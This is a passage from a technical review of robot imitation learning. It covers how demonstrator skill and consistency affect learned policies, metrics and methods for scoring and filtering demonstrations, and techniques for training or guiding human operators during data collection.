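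Shi and colleagues think differences in path are worth keeping but treat differences in pace as noise. They trained a second model to estimate the pace from the observation, and used it to resample the demonstrations in time. This improved performance by 15%, the gain they would expect from 2.5 times as much pretraining data. Guo and colleagues consider the extra drop in performance from mixing operators on Square consistent with the same explanation, because their two groups differed so much in speed, but they did not test this by equalizing the speeds.

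More data can make a large model worse if much of it is poor. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) sorted human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality, then trained models from scratch on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them. Without labels on the recordings, performance could fall as the dataset grew and its average quality dropped. When each recording was labelled with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and any mistakes, performance kept improving up to the full dataset.

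The labels let the policy learn a separate average for each quality level. In the 2 cm example, a policy trained with labels can predict 2 cm for the high-quality recordings and 1 cm for the rest. When the robot runs, its instruction specifies high quality, so it moves by 2 cm. The policy can still learn what shirts look like and how cloth behaves from the weak recordings. However, someone has to judge the quality of the recordings before training.

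A more recent comparison, *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller benefit from quality labels. The study pretrained three models on 5,000 crowdsourced simulator demonstrations, many with hesitation and detours, then fine-tuned them on 354 demonstrations of 24 other tasks. The labels came from a formula that measured how steadily each recording progressed toward its goal. The table gives average success rates over 1,200 trials per policy.

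| Model | No crowdsourced pretraining | Crowdsourced data | Crowdsourced data with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.8% | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| X-VLA | 6.2% | 25.8% | 27.8% |

The imperfect data improved all three models, and the gains were very large for π0.5 and X-VLA. The labels added less than a point for π0.5. Across three seeds per model, labels improved the result in six of nine cases, made no difference in one and lowered it in two. On a real robot, pretraining π0.5 on a larger set of the simulated demonstrations raised success across ten tasks from 9.6% to 31.7%, and adding labels raised it only slightly further, to 32.5%.

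Some of the gain in simulation must come from familiarity, because the pretraining and test tasks shared the same robot and objects. The researchers also had no equally large set of expert recordings, so their results show that crowdsourced data was much better than none, but not how much its flaws reduced performance. Labels may have had a smaller effect partly because a formula for progress can undervalue careful preparation or recovery from an error, which a human judge might recognize. Every model also finished its training on demonstrations of the test tasks, which may have corrected bad habits with or without labels.

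Another way to remove human inconsistency is to generate demonstrations with reinforcement learning. *Beyond Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that does this to produce smooth, consistent recordings of simulated tasks. A vision-language-action model trained on these recordings significantly outperformed one trained on human demonstrations. The generated movements were more efficient as well as more consistent, so the result doesn't show which of the two qualities mattered.

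### When mixing skill does harm

Mixed-skill data usually produces a worse policy than the same number of skilled demonstrations if the task is hard enough to reveal a difference. Few teams can choose between the two. More often, they have a limited number of good recordings and can add weaker ones.

Adding weaker demonstrations can be worthwhile for a recurrent policy. Guo and colleagues doubled sets of 12, 16, 32 and 40 "better" demonstrations of Square by adding equal numbers of "worse" ones, and success rose each time. With a 25-second limit, adding 40 weak demonstrations to 40 good ones had the same effect as adding about 18 good ones. This is less than the exchange rate between weak and good demonstrations would suggest, because mixing demonstrations from different people carries an extra penalty. Weak demonstrations also take longer to record, so if operators' time is the only cost,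 adding them is cheaper than adding good ones only when inexperienced operators earn less than about a quarter of experienced operators' hourly pay.

Added data most clearly hurt plain cloning on Square and the unlabeled laundry models. A memory of recent steps would have helped the first separate good behavior from bad, and labels would have helped the second. The café experiment in *RoboCrowd* suggests that the order of training matters too, because finishing with expert data alone avoided most of the harm from the public's recordings. Yan and colleagues used a similar order, training on crowdsourced data first and demonstrations of the target tasks last.

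The effect of operator skill also depends on the task. Lift was too easy for skill to matter, while Transport from images remained sensitive to it even with diffusion policies. In real-robot experiments in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lower-quality demonstrations appeared to harm a diffusion policy on the Figure-8 task, but demonstration quality was not the main limit on success in a bookshelf task.

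A policy trained on weak demonstrations may learn to work slowly even if its success rate barely drops. With 100 seconds per trial, Guo and colleagues' policies trained on weak demonstrations of the Square task succeeded almost as often as those trained on good ones, but completed 26% fewer tasks in the same amount of robot time.

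## How demonstration quality is measured and used to select data

A team with recordings from many people has to decide which recordings to train on and how much weight to give each. The robomimic researchers knew how experienced their operators were, but most collections lack such labels and are too large for anyone to watch in full. A large collection is also not necessarily useful. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DROID, a collection of 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions. OpenVLA's developers gave DROID much less weight when training their large robot policy because it lowered performance. Many researchers have therefore looked for formulas that score demonstrations automatically.

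### Scores for a single recording

The scores that are easiest to compute need only the robot's movement log. In the table, x_t is the gripper's position at step t, a_t is the command, and b_t is 1 when the command closes the gripper and 0 when it opens it. T is the number of steps and D is the duration in seconds.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | D | Why the task took that long |
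| Path length | Σ ‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖ | Whether a detour had a purpose |
| Jerk | (1/T) Σ ‖x_t‴‖, where x‴ is the rate of change of acceleration | Clumsiness at low speed |
| Stalling | Share of steps with ‖a_t‖ below a threshold | Whether the operator was hesitating or checking |
| Gripper chatter | (1/D) Σ abs(b_{t+1} − b_t) | A single opening at the wrong moment |
| Saturation | Share of steps with a command near its limit, averaged over directions | Whether a fast movement was under control |

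Yamaguchi and colleagues compared novices with experts by path length and jerk. With the ordinary picture of the robot hand, novices' wrists traveled 2.01 meters per successful trial, compared with 1.55 meters for experts. Narayanan and colleagues measured stalling, chatter and saturation. They set the stalling threshold based on the actions in each recording, so an operator who moves slowly throughout doesn't count as stalled.

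Raw jerk depends heavily on speed. If a person repeats the same movement at half speed, the jerk at each point falls to an eighth, and a slow operator can look very smooth. Narayanan and colleagues use a version that corrects for this, the log dimensionless jerk:

LDLJ = ln[(D³ / v_max²) ∫ ‖q‴(t)‖² dt]

Here q‴(t) is the jerk of the robot's joints and v_max is their highest speed. A higher score means rougher motion. Halving the speed of the whole movement leaves the score unchanged, but adding a pause raises it. Suppose the arm is already at rest above a peg and the operator waits there for as long as the rest of the task takes. The duration D doubles, D³ grows eightfold, and the score rises by ln 8, or about 2.1, although the arm moves exactly as before.

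Another way to measure smoothness is to break the motion down by frequency. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reduces this breakdown to one number, which is higher for motion with many oscillations and corrections. By design, the number does not depend on whether the task succeeded, because less expert recordings can contain recoveries and unusual situations that help a policy.

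### Variation between one person's trials

Consistency scores compare several trials instead of judging each alone. Suppose two people each carry a cup across a table four times. The first goes around a laptop every time, with path lengths of 80, 82, 78 and 80 cm. The second sometimes goes around it and sometimes straight over it, with path lengths of 50, 90, 55 and 85 cm. The range (longest path minus shortest) is 4 cm for the first person and 40 cm for the second. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) is 1.4/80 ≈ 0.02 for the first and 17.7/70 ≈ 0.25 for the second.

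A filter for short paths would select the second person, whose paths average 70 cm, and would keep the two trips over the laptop. A consistency score would rank the first person higher, but it would also give a high rank to someone who spilled the coffee the same way four times.

In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such variation predicts what a robot learns. In one study, 24 people guided a robot arm by hand around a box to press nine targets, three times on each of two days. In another, 30 people guided an arm carrying a bottle under an obstacle and had to keep the liquid inside below a marked line. The researchers calculated up to ten measures for every demonstration, including path length, jerk, motor effort and distance from the joint limits. They took the range of each measure within a set of one person's demonstrations, then used a clustering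 algorithm to divide the sets into a consistent and an inconsistent group based on these ranges.

They then trained a separate model on each set. Models trained on consistent sets pressed 76% of the targets, compared with 24% for inconsistent ones. In the bottle task, the average scores were 79% and 25%. The button result is stronger evidence because half of the bottle score depended on how little jerk, acceleration and tilt the learned movement had, so the scoring itself favored smooth demonstrations. When the researchers trained a diffusion model on the bottle data, the gap was smaller, at 84% against 70%, and 26% against 22% for new bottle positions.

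Sakr and colleagues also report that the ranges account for 70% of the variation in success in the button task and 89% in the bottle task. These figures come from regressions with many interaction terms and were measured on the same data used to fit them. The bottle study also had only 60 sets, so predictions for new people would probably be less accurate.

A formula from Sun and colleagues compares demonstrations point by point. They resample each one to 100 points and calculate

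(1/100) Σ_t Var_i(p_t^(i))

where p_t^(i) is the gripper's position at point t of demonstration i. The result is high when people take different routes. A companion measure replaces position with progress along the path, so it rises when they slow down or pause in different places. Resampling hides differences in overall pace, however. Two people who follow the same path, one at half the other's speed throughout, get a variance of zero on both measures, although their commands at each step differ by a factor of two. This is the kind of difference that Shi and colleagues treat as noise in training large policies.

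### Action consistency and state diversity

In 2023, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, proposed judging a dataset by how well it keeps the trained policy in situations that the demonstrations cover. They prove that the mismatch between the states that the policy visits and those that the demonstrator visits is at most

(1/H) Σ_t (H − t) d_t

where H is the number of steps, t runs from 0 to H − 1, and d_t is the disagreement between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's at step t. In a task of 200 steps, disagreement at the start gets 200 times the weight of disagreement at the end, because it has the rest of the task in which to push the robot off course. Scores that average over a whole recording ignore this.

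To estimate how hard the demonstrator's actions are to imitate, they measure action variance, the opposite of action consistency:

ActionVariance = (1/N) Σ ‖a − ā(s)‖²

The sum covers all N recorded steps, and ā(s) is the average action in recorded states close to s. State similarity, the opposite of state diversity, is the average share of the dataset that lies close to a given state. Li and colleagues used a version that averages over a fixed number of nearest neighbors. This version compares only the robot's own position, so it counts two sensible actions as inconsistent when the arm starts from the same place and reaches left for one object and right for another.

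Diversity in demonstrations can help or hurt, depending on its source. In a simulation by Belkhale and colleagues, a scripted demonstrator steered a point around an obstacle. The researchers added random disturbances either to the point's motion, which the script then corrected, or to the script's commands, choosing the amounts so that both datasets covered equally varied states. With ten demonstrations and the strongest disturbances, policies trained on the data with disturbed motion succeeded in 100% of test runs, compared with 88% for those trained on the data with disturbed commands.

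Even useful diversity helps only up to a point. In a scripted version of the Square task with 50 demonstrations, increasing the disturbances to the motion raised the policy's success rate from 40% to 70%, but increasing them further reduced it to 30% because the recordings were then spread too thinly.

Action variance does not track policy success in robomimic's human data for the Square task. Policies trained on demonstrations from the "better", "okay" and "worse" operators succeeded 36%, 12% and 2% of the time, but the action variances were 0.062, 0.099 and 0.061, so the "worse" operators appeared slightly more consistent than the "better" ones. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the measure did not capture differences in strategy that only become apparent over many steps, such as grasping different parts of the nut. Slow movement could also contribute, because commanding the same motions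 at half speed halves every action and cuts the variance to a quarter.

### Selecting by smoothness or predictability

The simplest selection method uses movement logs to score each recording for smoothness and drops the roughest. Sahota summarizes several recent results of this kind in *Everyone Is Scoring Robot Data, Nobody Is Looking at It*. Sahota works for Voxel51, which sells software for inspecting datasets, and argues that people should look at recordings before deleting them.

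According to Sahota, the method in *Learning from the Best* (2026) selected the smoothest 50 of 300 demonstrations of robomimic's Transport task. A policy trained on those 50 succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 39% for one trained on all 300. On a real pushing task, a version of the method that accounts for contact kept 100 of 200 demonstrations and raised success from 68% to 88%.

Sahota also tested the frequency-based score on demonstrations recorded by five older adults at a retirement facility. The researchers kept the best-scoring 60% from each person, which prevented the filter from removing the slowest participants altogether. Fine-tuning π0.5 on the selected demonstrations raised its average success rate from 15% to 38%. Ranking 300 simulated demonstrations took ten seconds with the score, compared with five to six hours for two methods that required training.

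Hejna and colleagues' method, DemInf, looks for actions that are varied overall but predictable in any given situation. It estimates the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the variety of actions in the whole dataset, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Suppose a cup stands on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half. An operator who always reaches toward the cup produces one bit of variety and no remaining uncertainty, for a score of one bit. If the operator reaches left or right at random, the variety and the remaining uncertainty are both one bit, so the score is zero. An operator who always reaches left also scores zero, because the actions have no variety.

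Robot data is too complex for direct counting, so DemInf first trains neural networks to compress each state and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers. For every recorded pair, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest pair. It then counts how many other states, n_s, and how many other actions, n_a, lie within that distance, and gives the pair a score of

−ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1)

plus a constant. The function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. If many similar states came with different actions, n_s is large and the score falls. DemInf averages the scores over each demonstration and drops the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

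Hejna and colleagues started with 300 demonstrations for each robomimic task, filtered them, and trained image-based policies on those that remained. Filtering raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points on Can. On Square, DemInf was the only method they tested that did better than training on all the data.

DemInf was also applied to recordings from the RoboCrowd café. Policies trained on the half it kept scored better than policies trained on all the recordings, and beat policies trained on a random half by a wider margin. This answers part of what the café study left open by showing that screening can prevent some of the harm from mixing in the public's recordings. But the datasets included expert demonstrations, so a filter could have done well just by finding those.

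In two further tasks on a real robot, half the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes such as dropped objects, long detours and jerky motion. Filtering helped with putting a dish in a rack. For the harder task of putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than training on the selected half, which in turn worked much better than training on a random half. Bad data can therefore be worth keeping when good data is scarce. Deliberate mistakes may be easier to detect than ordinary clumsiness.

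Unlike most smoothness scores, DemInf can score a demonstration higher for pausing. A long pause is very predictable because the robot stays in the same state and repeatedly does nothing. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses and failed attempts before using DemInf.

They also advise against dropping individual low-scoring steps. In the "better" recordings of Square, the score was highest while the arm moved freely and lowest while the gripper was closing on the nut, because the exact moment it closes is hard to predict. Dropping the lowest-scoring steps would therefore remove the grasp.

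### Selecting by the policy's results

Other methods judge demonstrations by what a trained policy does with them. The method in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, called Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run versions of the policy from different stages of training, and record which runs succeed and which fail.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the successful runs from the failed ones.
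4. Apply the classifier to the human demonstrations, drop those that resemble failures, and train a new policy on the rest.

The last step can also drop a successful demonstration if its strategy didn't work for the policy. The classifier is a very small network, and the researchers choose the version that does best on runs outside its training data, so that it doesn't just memorize its training runs.

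The trial runs are the main burden. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports a comparison in which Demo-SCORE used 100 runs per simulated task, 25 from each of four stages of training, and only 25 runs on a physical robot. A simpler score, which measures how closely a demonstration resembles the policy's successful runs, performed about as well.

Influence estimates indicate how a policy's results would change if one demonstration had slightly less weight in training. The direct test is to retrain the policy without each demonstration in turn, which takes 300 training runs for 300 demonstrations. Influence functions approximate the answer from a single trained policy by comparing the direction in which a demonstration pushes the policy's parameters with the direction that would improve the policy's results. According to Narayanan and colleagues, CUPID ranks demonstrations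 by their effect on the policy's performance when it runs. Users can then drop the most harmful demonstrations or choose the most helpful ones from a larger pool. Sahota reports an average gain of 38 percentage points on a real robot's Figure-8 task.

DataMIL has a similar aim but uses datamodels, which predict how well a policy will perform based on which data it is trained on. It prioritizes the recordings predicted to improve performance on the target task.

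SCIZOR estimates how much each step of a recording advances the task and removes steps that contribute little, along with near-duplicates. This can save the good part of a recording that contains one long fumble. Because SCIZOR scores progress rather than predictability, it would not necessarily remove a grasp, as a step-by-step version of DemInf would. A moment spent checking the alignment is at greater risk of removal than a grasp because it produces no progress that a camera can detect.

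### When a good score selects bad data

Sahota describes two 2026 audits in which the same researcher planted known defects in simulated demonstrations and tested whether scores could detect them. The audits use AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen defective demonstration below a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Tremor, noise and truncated recordings were easy to find. A method that looks for unusual combinations of features reached 0.968, and removing the recordings it flagged restored all the lost performance. When the defect was instead a gripper that opened while carrying an object, smoothness reached only 0.244, meaning it usually ranked the defective demonstration above the clean one. A policy trained on the smoothest data succeeded in 27.3% of trials, compared with 36.0% without any filtering. The arm moves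 just as smoothly after dropping the object, so the actions alone show little sign of the defect. Scores that used the robot's states did find it, but filtering with the best of them recovered only about a third of the performance that perfect filtering would have.

In the other audit, detecting defective demonstrations more accurately did not reliably lead to a better policy. The policy trained on data selected with the highest-AUROC score (0.804) succeeded in 13.3% of trials. Another score had an AUROC of only 0.638, but its policy succeeded in 90.0% of trials, close to the 93.3% achieved with perfect filtering. Five of the seven scores initially separated good demonstrations from defective ones perfectly, but only because the defective recordings had a different length. Once the researcher removed this difference, those five scores did no better than chance.

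Each result comes from three training runs, so the exact success rates could change. The finding that smoothness failed on the dropped object is easier to trust because the failure has a clear cause. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, the value of consistent data also depended on the policy's input, which is another reason to test a quality score on the policy that will use the data.

### Keeping everything and labeling it

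Dropping a demonstration also discards any good parts it has. An alternative is to keep all the recordings and give the learner information about their quality. In 2022, Beliaev and colleagues proposed estimating each demonstrator's expertise while training the policy. Belkhale and colleagues point out that this method requires a record of who gave each demonstration.

In a simple model, operator i takes the skilled action with probability β_i and otherwise acts at random. Training alternates between two steps. One estimates the skilled action, giving more weight to operators with a high β, and the other estimates each operator's β from how often their actions match the estimated skilled action. If two operators usually move the gripper 2 cm at a certain point and a third moves it anywhere between 0 and 4 cm, the third gets a low β and has less influence on the policy.

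Scoring each person by how closely their demonstrations agree with everyone else's works for slips, because different people make different ones. It can fail when most newcomers share a wrong belief about the controls, because they agree with one another and the one person who understands the device looks like the outlier. A single score per person also hides any improvement between their first attempt and their fiftieth.

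Another way to use weak data is to label whole recordings by quality, as with the π0.7 laundry models, but labels from a progress formula added little in Yan and colleagues' study.

Labels can also describe single actions by their advantage, which is how much better the expected result is after an action than it usually is from the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose 60% of attempts succeed once the gripper is above a peg, but 80% succeed when the operator first stops to check the alignment. The value V of the state is 0.6 and the value Q of stopping is 0.8, so the pause has an advantage of +0.2. A stalling score would penalize the same pause. The robotics company Physical Intelligence conditions its late-2025 model, π*0.6, on advantage. But the sign of the advantage depends on how the developers define a good result. If they subtract enough for each second, the pause has a negative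 advantage.

### Clumsiness or care

The most serious objection to filtering for speed and smoothness is that people also move slowly or indirectly on purpose. Someone carrying hot coffee may slow down near a child, take a longer path around a laptop, and stop to let the liquid settle. A filter could remove these recordings and keep those from people who didn't take such precautions.

Some evidence suggests that roughness among newcomers mostly reflects poor control. In Vanc and colleagues' study, demonstrations with much hesitation or repeated reorientation were less likely to work when the robot replayed them. The people whose demonstrations worked moved smoothly and seemed to have planned the whole task before they started. In Sakr and colleagues' button task, the first round contained more inconsistent sets than later ones, which would fit with people still finding a way around the box.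 The gains from smoothness filters also suggest that the filters removed more harmful data than useful data in those tasks.

But in several experiments, longer demonstrations were better. A filter that favors short paths would tend to remove the search movement that helped the Maniformer team's policy choose the correct arm, and the detours that people took in order to teach in Ho and colleagues' grid experiment. The *Visible Touch* researchers even stopped screening for success because it left them with shorter, less useful recordings.

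Careful and clumsy demonstrations also don't always produce the same measurements. In Sakr and colleagues' bottle task, participants who wanted to avoid a spill had a reason to move smoothly, so a low-jerk filter would favor the behavior they were aiming for. A filter for short duration could have worked against it. Sakr and colleagues reduce this conflict by scoring consistency rather than absolute values, so a person who takes the same long path every time still counts as a good demonstrator. This scoring accommodates people who are consistently careful, but not someone who slows down only once, when a child is nearby.

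A more selective approach penalizes only differences that matter to the task. *Shades of Success* (2026) presents a system that learns from demonstrations which relations between objects people keep constant, then measures how far a robot's movement departs from them. If people always hold the cup level but carry it at many different heights, the system counts tilt as an error but not height. The system assesses robot movements, but the same principle could avoid penalizing a deliberate detour in a human recording. The approach depends on demonstrators being able to show the constraint. If a joystick makes every newcomer tilt the cup by a different amount, tilt will appear free to vary.

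Scores based on task outcomes avoid part of the objection because they don't assume that fast or smooth is good. If stopping above the peg makes success more likely, Demo-SCORE, influence estimates and advantage labels can all give higher scores to the operators who stopped. These methods can still reject a careful strategy that the current policy can't copy, such as one that relies on touch when the robot has no touch sensor. They also don't measure anything that the definition of success leaves out. If a run succeeds whenever the cup reaches the other side of the table, a quick carry that arrives 95% of the time and always spills a little will score higher than a slow one that arrives 90% of the time and never spills.

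## Helping people give better demonstrations

Filtering can only select from existing recordings, so if every newcomer tilted the cup, it cannot yield a recording in which the cup stayed level. Several research groups have therefore tried to improve demonstrations during collection, through feedback, training or help built into the interface.

### Feedback after each attempt

Narayanan and colleagues, who work at Siemens, built a system that gives operators written advice after every attempt. It addresses the link between the motion an operator intends and the commands they give, and leaves the device and its mapping unchanged. They used it with a humanoid robot that operators controlled through a VR headset with hand tracking. The system works as follows:

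1. Before collection starts, experts record reference demonstrations, and the task is split into an ordered list of subtasks.
2. For every 2.5 seconds of video, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and produces text) compares recent images with captioned images from an expert's attempt. It estimates which subtask the operator is on and how much of it is complete, and flags problems such as progress going backward.
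3. Software converts this estimate into overall progress, 100/L × (i − 1 + c/100), where L is the number of subtasks, i is the current one and c is its percentage of completion. An operator halfway through the third of four subtasks is at 62.5.
4. Separately, software measures jerk, stalling, gripper chatter and saturation in the robot's movement log. It combines them into a score from 0 to 10 and marks the segments that exceed thresholds based on the expert demonstrations.
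5. The software matches each marked segment with the subtask under way at that moment.
6. A language model turns all this into advice about what went wrong, where it happened and what to change next time.

After some failed handovers between the robot's two hands, for example, the system advised gripping the object at its far edge to leave room for the receiving hand. Another handover succeeded, but the log showed that both arms had stretched almost to their joint limits, which was hard to see in the video.

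The researchers first checked the system on 100 recorded attempts, of which an expert had judged 28 to be failures. The system caught 24 of the 28 and wrongly flagged two successes. In most of the failures it missed, something partly blocked the camera's view. This check measured how well the system detects failures, but the system is mainly meant to find problems in successful attempts. For the causes of problems, the researchers report only that the system and an expert agreed in most cases. The system was also slower than an expert reviewer, who took 15 seconds. It needed 43 seconds after a 50-second attempt, or about 20 if it started during the attempt.

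In the pilot study, three novices each attempted a handover task 30 times. The one who received advice succeeded in 87% of attempts, and the two without advice succeeded in 67% and 53%. One of those two had received advice on a different task, where they succeeded in 93% of attempts. However, that person was faster at the handover than the novice who received advice on it (45 seconds against 51).

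The study had only three participants, so it provides very little evidence about whether the advice works. Only one person did the handover task with advice, and that person may have been the best operator. The paper's small standard errors measure variation between one person's attempts, so they don't indicate how another person would respond. The system that gave the advice also scored the attempts, which would favor anyone who learned to satisfy its thresholds. The researchers did not train a policy on the recordings.

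### Training people before they record

Training can target how well people handle the robot or their understanding of what the robot needs from a demonstration. Early work concentrated on handling. *Training Human Teacher to Improve Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sakr, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reported a pilot study on kinesthetic teaching. Freeman's *Train to Train*, a related student project, divided nine novices into three groups, which learned with an instructor's hand over theirs, by watching, or by trying things out. The hand-over-hand group's paths appeared better in length and closer to an expert's, but each group had only three people.

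A larger study, *Curricula for teaching end-users to kinesthetically program collaborative robots* (Ajaykumar, Hager and Huang, 2023), found no clear benefit from teaching general handling skills. One group took an hour-long course in which they moved each joint to its limits, grasped nine objects and watched a video about planning. The other group spent the hour programming the robot to build a block tower. In a second session, both groups programmed the robot to insert blocks, pour screws, hang a towel and stack lids. The groups did not differ significantly. Free practice may already teach these skills well enough, or an hour may be too short for a course to show an advantage.

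Sun and colleagues instead taught people a style of demonstration that suits the learning algorithm, with the consistent paths, grasps and timing that had worked best in their simulations. They randomly assigned 20 novices to learn this style or to practice without guidance. Participants wore a headset and moved real objects by hand while keeping their fingertips aligned with a virtual gripper. The trained group also saw a tube around the recommended path, colored cues for the grasp angle, and a bar that turned red when they moved too fast.

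Each participant practiced 90 times on a prism-shaped block. The researchers then switched off the cues, collected 30 new demonstrations per task from each person, and trained a separate policy on each set. They tested each policy in ten trials on a real robot, or 20 for the obstacle task. A separate group of ten novices received live warnings about speed, collisions and reachability during practice and recording. The table shows the policies' average success rates, with rates from before the participants' training in brackets.

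| Task | Trained group | Unguided practice | Live warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the prism | 75% (14%) | 15% (17%) | 20% |
| Lifting a cube | 91% (22%) | 25% (22%) | 27% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Reaching around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% | not tested |
| Grasping five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% | not tested |

Unguided practice did not improve the policies, even though practice usually makes people faster. The trained group's paths became much more alike, as position variance on the prism task fell from 0.0046 to 0.0007 square meters. The obstacle task helps check whether training merely taught one movement, because participants had to demonstrate routes on both sides of the obstacle. The policies used both routes, and the trained group's policies did better on each.

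The study is the strongest evidence that training people can improve a policy, but it tested only one learning method with a fixed number of demonstrations. Participants used their own hands, so the study doesn't show that the same cues would help someone struggling with a joystick. The comparison with live warnings can't show whether training is generally better than live help, because the warnings and the training cues covered different things.

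Earlier studies disagree about whether the benefits of such training last once the guidance stops. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), guidance helped novices teach a motorized pendulum, but they kept little of the improvement without it. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports that novices who taught a small robot arm kept their teaching ability and could apply it to other skills.

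People can also learn where to give demonstrations, which improves the dataset's coverage rather than the individual recordings. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (Sakr, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 24 novices used a joystick to teach a robot to cross a maze from anywhere in a starting zone. After each demonstration, the robot retrained its model and tested it from 56 starting points. An augmented-reality headset then highlighted where the model was most uncertain, based on missed targets, collisions and paths that left the workspace.

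Before training, most participants spread their demonstrations over a grid and gave a median of six or seven. After three guided rounds, they chose mainly the corners and needed a median of four, with about the same coverage. Sakr and colleagues report that efficiency, the share of successful starting points divided by the number of demonstrations, rose by 140% to 164% on the same task and by 146% to 198% on a new one. The change in medians alone would raise efficiency by only about 50% to 75%, so people who started with very many demonstrations may account for much of the gain. The study also had no group that practiced without guidance. Eight of the 24 participants felt they had done worse after training, apparently because they doubted that so few demonstrations were enough.

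### Matching the demonstrations already collected

A newcomer who joins an existing project may handle the robot well but do the task differently from earlier demonstrators. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, built an interface that steers new demonstrators toward the existing style. It starts with a base policy trained on one proficient operator's data. For each new state s and action a, it calculates

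M = 1 − min((π_base(s) − a)² / λ, 1)

where π_base(s) is the action the base policy predicts and λ sets how much disagreement is acceptable. If λ is 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 gives a compatibility of 0.75, and a difference of 0.4 or more gives zero. The formula applies only in familiar states. The base policy consists of five networks, and when their predictions differ widely, the software treats the state as new and sets M to 1. A newcomer can therefore add behavior in unfamiliar situations but not contradict the existing data in familiar ones.

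Participants first watched five examples in the style of the original operator. As they recorded, an indicator turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. The software rejected a demonstration if the number of completely incompatible actions exceeded 5% of the accepted length. It then replayed the three worst stretches beside a similar part of an original demonstration.

The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks, which people performed from a web browser, and one real task, in which they guided a robot arm by hand to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The table shows the policies' success rates before and after adding the newcomers' demonstrations.

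| Task | Original data only | Plus unguided | Plus unguided, filtered | Plus guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut on a peg, 16 people | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer, 4 people | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Egg on a plate, 4 people | 60.0% | 30.0% | not tested | 85.0% |

Guidance worked better than using the same formula to remove incompatible actions afterward. Filtering leaves gaps where it removes data, while a guided person can record a compatible movement instead. The hammer and egg results are less certain than they look, because the same four people always recorded without guidance first and so had more practice by the time they received it. For the nut, the researchers assigned people at random, but the guided data improved on the original policy by only 2.4 percentage points.

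In the egg task, the original operator tilted the pan forward and some newcomers tilted it sideways. Either way can deliver the egg, so the interface was correcting a difference in style, not necessarily a mistake.

### Prepared motions that the policy can also trigger

Some motions stay difficult however well a person understands the task. A person can't turn their wrist through several full revolutions to unscrew a cap, but many robots can. Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues, in *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, give operators prepared motions, called Teleoperation Augmentation Primitives, which they can trigger by voice, menu or button. These primitives repair the link between the intended motion and what the device allows, and so enlarge the operator's choice set. There are four types:

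- **Axis locks** hold chosen directions fixed, so an operator could level a cup, lock its rotation and then only have to move it sideways.
- **Perching waypoints** take the gripper to a preset pose, for instance one from which its camera can see the target.
- **Anchors** store the gripper's current pose so that a later motion can refer to it.
- **Routines** carry out a fixed sequence, such as unscrewing a cap.

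The recorder stores each button press alongside the robot's motion. For K primitives, the policy learns to predict

a_t = [x_t, p_t]

where x_t is the ordinary movement command and p_t contains K numbers, each +1 around the start of its primitive and −1 otherwise. When the policy runs and one of these numbers rises above zero, the primitive takes control until it finishes. The policy therefore has to learn when to unscrew the cap, but not how.

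To measure the effect on policies, the researchers took existing human demonstrations of two simulated tasks and inserted primitives where an operator would plausibly have used them. In robomimic's Square task, a waypoint brought the nut above the peg and the peg into the wrist camera's view. In the other task, the robot opened a drawer, put a mug inside and closed the drawer. An anchor stored the drawer's position, and a routine later moved the mug there. The researchers kept the demonstrations that still succeeded and tested each diffusion policy in 1,500 trials.

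| Task | Original demonstrations | Primitives inserted, no trigger to learn | Primitives inserted, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 37.2% | 29.7% | 53.1% |
| Mug in drawer | 20.3% | 24.3% | 32.3% |

In the middle column, the policy had to imitate the prepared motion as if a person had made it. On Square, this worked less well than training on the original demonstrations, so assistance that helps an operator can harm a policy that can't also invoke it. With the mug, about a third of the gain came from the more regular motion and the rest from the learned trigger. Two other types of policy also improved on both tasks.

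Learned triggers can fire at the wrong time. In 163 of the 1,500 Square trials, the policy started the waypoint motion before the robot was holding the nut. In the mug task, it started the carrying routine 106 times with nothing in the gripper, and all of those trials failed.

Operators used the primitives while recording demonstrations on a real robot, and the researchers compared policies trained on that data with and without the trigger. The policy with the trigger unscrewed a cap in 14 of 21 trials, while the policy without it succeeded in eight. A closed cap and one turned once look almost the same on camera, so the policy without the trigger often lifted too early. The difference was only one or two trials for drawing liquid from a vial and transferring liquid between containers.

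These experiments provide little evidence about newcomers. The original Square demonstrations came from a proficient operator, and the researchers did not measure whether primitives made anyone's work easier. Someone also has to design each primitive for its task.

### Taking over only at difficult moments

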